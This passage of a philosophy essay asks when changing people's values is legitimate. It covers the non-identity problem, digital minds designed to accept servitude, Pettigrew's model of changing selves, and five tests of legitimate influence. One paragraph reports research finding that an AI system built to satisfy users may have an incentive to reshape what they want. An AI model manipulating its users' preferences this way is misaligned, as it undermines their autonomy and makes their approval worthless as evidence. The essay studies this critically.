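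The government might invoke the non-identity problem and reply that the programme cannot have made most residents of 2126 worse off, since they would not exist without it. But this reply does not cover what the programme does to people who already exist. The child in the classroom in 2110 exists whichever lesson her teacher gives her, so she can make the ordinary complaint that a different lesson would have served her better.

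The reply is much stronger when someone designs a being together with its values. In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that people will be able to create digital minds, and could design them to willingly perform, and even enjoy, kinds of servitude that might still be bad, without ever complaining. Such a being had no earlier values for its makers to override. It also could not have been a free spirit instead, because a mind with different wishes would have been a different mind.

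Someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter may see nothing wrong with making happy servants. Parfit's approach to the non-identity problem suggests an objection. If the makers could have created the same number of other beings with better lives, they chose the worse option, even though they harmed nobody. But if satisfaction is the measure of a good life, the servants have lives as good as anyone's. To say the other beings' lives would have been better, we need a measure like Sen's, which is based on what a being can do and be.

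Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the example for a practical reason. Much past moral progress happened because mistreated groups spoke for themselves, through argument, protest and strikes. Victims who cannot speak cannot do this. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention chickens, of which people slaughter some 200 million a day. Beings who never complain would be in the same position, and so would the residents of 2126. If the formula treated one district badly, its people would not object, and officials who wanted to be fair might never find out.

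This reason for keeping the capacity to object holds whether or not objecting is good for the person who does it. It applies equally to adults, children and designed beings.

### Which values should judge the change

People have to use some values to judge a change in values, and the values held before the change can lead to a different judgment from the values held after it. Suppose a woman in 2026 is considering a treatment that would make her content with the formula. On a scale from 0 to 100, she now rates a life with the treatment at 30 and a life without it at 60. After the treatment, she would rate her life at 90.

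The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person in this position should take a weighted average of how her earlier and later selves would rate each option. If she gives her present values a weight of *w*, which is between 0 and 1, the treatment scores

30*w* + 90(1 − *w*)

and refusing it scores 60, because her values then stay the same. The treatment comes out ahead if *w* is less than one half. So the answer depends on how much weight she owes to the person she is now, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

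The method seems sensible for someone deciding whether to have children or change career, but it is less safe when somebody else controls the change. If ratings had no upper limit, a strong enough treatment could make her later self so satisfied that the treatment would score best at any weight below 1. A government could make its policy score best by making people easier to please.

AI researchers have encountered the same problem. In a 2024 paper on preferences that AI systems can influence, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed that a system whose goal is to satisfy its users may have an incentive to change what they want. They compared eight standards for judging such a system, including users' original preferences and their final ones. Each standard either could reward unwanted influence or was so cautious that the system might do very little.

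People not yet born have no earlier self for the government to consult, so it can only compare the different people who might result. The table gives possible ratings by residents with two different upbringings.

| Residents' upbringing | Life with a say | Life under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Taught to want a say | 85 | 40 |
| Taught to accept the formula | 60 | 95 |

Each group prefers the arrangement it was raised to want, so each would approve of its own upbringing. If the government picked the happier outcome, it would choose the formula, because 95 is more than 85. But it could raise satisfaction further by teaching people to want still less. Always picking the happier outcome would therefore favour raising people to have the fewest wants, which almost nobody accepts as an aim of education.

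Tribe raised a similar problem when he criticised planners who take people's wants as given while making choices that will change them. He compared them to a marksman who shoots at a moving target without noticing that it is attached to his own arm. No neutral set of values can settle whether such a change is wrong, which is one reason many writers judge an influence by how it works rather than by the values it produces.

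### Tests of legitimate influence

Kanwal and Tran propose that people's values should develop in ways those people endorse on reflection, based on good information and protected against manipulation. Other writers suggest more specific tests. The table applies five of them to a school civics course on sharing water and to a treatment that removes resentment of unfairness.

| Test | Civics course | Treatment |
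|---|---|---|
| Openness: the influence works even if people know about it | Passes if pupils can learn why the course exists | Can pass, since a drug may work on people who know what it does |
| Reasons: people get arguments that they can reject | Passes if the course includes the case against the formula | Fails |
| Reversibility: people can later change back | Mostly passes, though schooling can have effects for decades | Doubtful, since treated people may not want to change back |
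| Endorsement from both sides: people approve before and after | Hard to apply to children with no earlier view | Fails for objectors, but may pass for volunteers |
| No gain to the influencer | Passes if independent teachers write the course | Fails if the government uses it to avoid complaints |

A civics course would fail on reasons, and perhaps on openness too, if its textbook called the formula natural and left out the formula's critics. Announcing an aim is clearly not enough, since the Chinese education ministry was open about wanting schools to teach correct values. The treatment shows the same limit. Colburn treats freedom from covert influence as necessary for a person's values to be her own, but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

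A strict reasons test would rule out most moral teaching in early childhood. Parents teach a three-year-old to take turns long before she can follow an argument for it, and Aristotle thought that moral education had to begin with habit. A more plausible version allows this teaching as long as children learn the reasons once they are old enough to understand them, and can then reject the habit.

The most demanding test requires people to endorse a change in their values both before and after it happens, but both requirements have faults. Approval afterwards proves little, because the influence may have produced it. Requiring approval beforehand would have let the Swiss men of 1959 veto the improvement in their own views. Even sincere approval can come from a suspect source. Colburn describes the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife whose upbringing taught her to want to be obedient.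 She does not want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she did. If such higher-order wishes always had authority, she should suppress her reluctance, even though it may be the part of her that her upbringing did not shape.

When someone gains by changing other people's values, the gain is best treated as a warning sign, not proof that the change is wrong. Parents gain when their children learn not to hit them, and the lesson is still a good one. A fanatic who gains nothing can do enormous damage. But when a government benefits from people's silence, outsiders have good reason to apply the other tests more carefully.

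The treatment is easier to defend when the person volunteers for it. Suppose a man has spent ten years brooding over a boundary dispute that he lost unfairly. He asks for a drug that will end his resentment for a year at a time. He approves beforehand and can reconsider before each renewal, and nobody else profits. Most people would let him take the drug, as they would let him try meditation for the same purpose.

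Giving a drug that removes resentment to everyone would be different from giving it to one person, even if everyone volunteered, because a person's resentment also protects other people. First players offer more in the ultimatum game, where the second player can refuse, than in the dictator game, where the second player cannot. If the drug made every second player accept any offer, and first players knew it, offers would probably fall. Everyone who took the drug could then end up with less, even though each of them would feel better.

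The government could teach the best cases for and against the formula in its schools and give residents a chance to replace it every twenty years. If residents understood the alternatives and kept the formula each time, their approval would be real evidence in its favour and would answer the objection raised in 2026.
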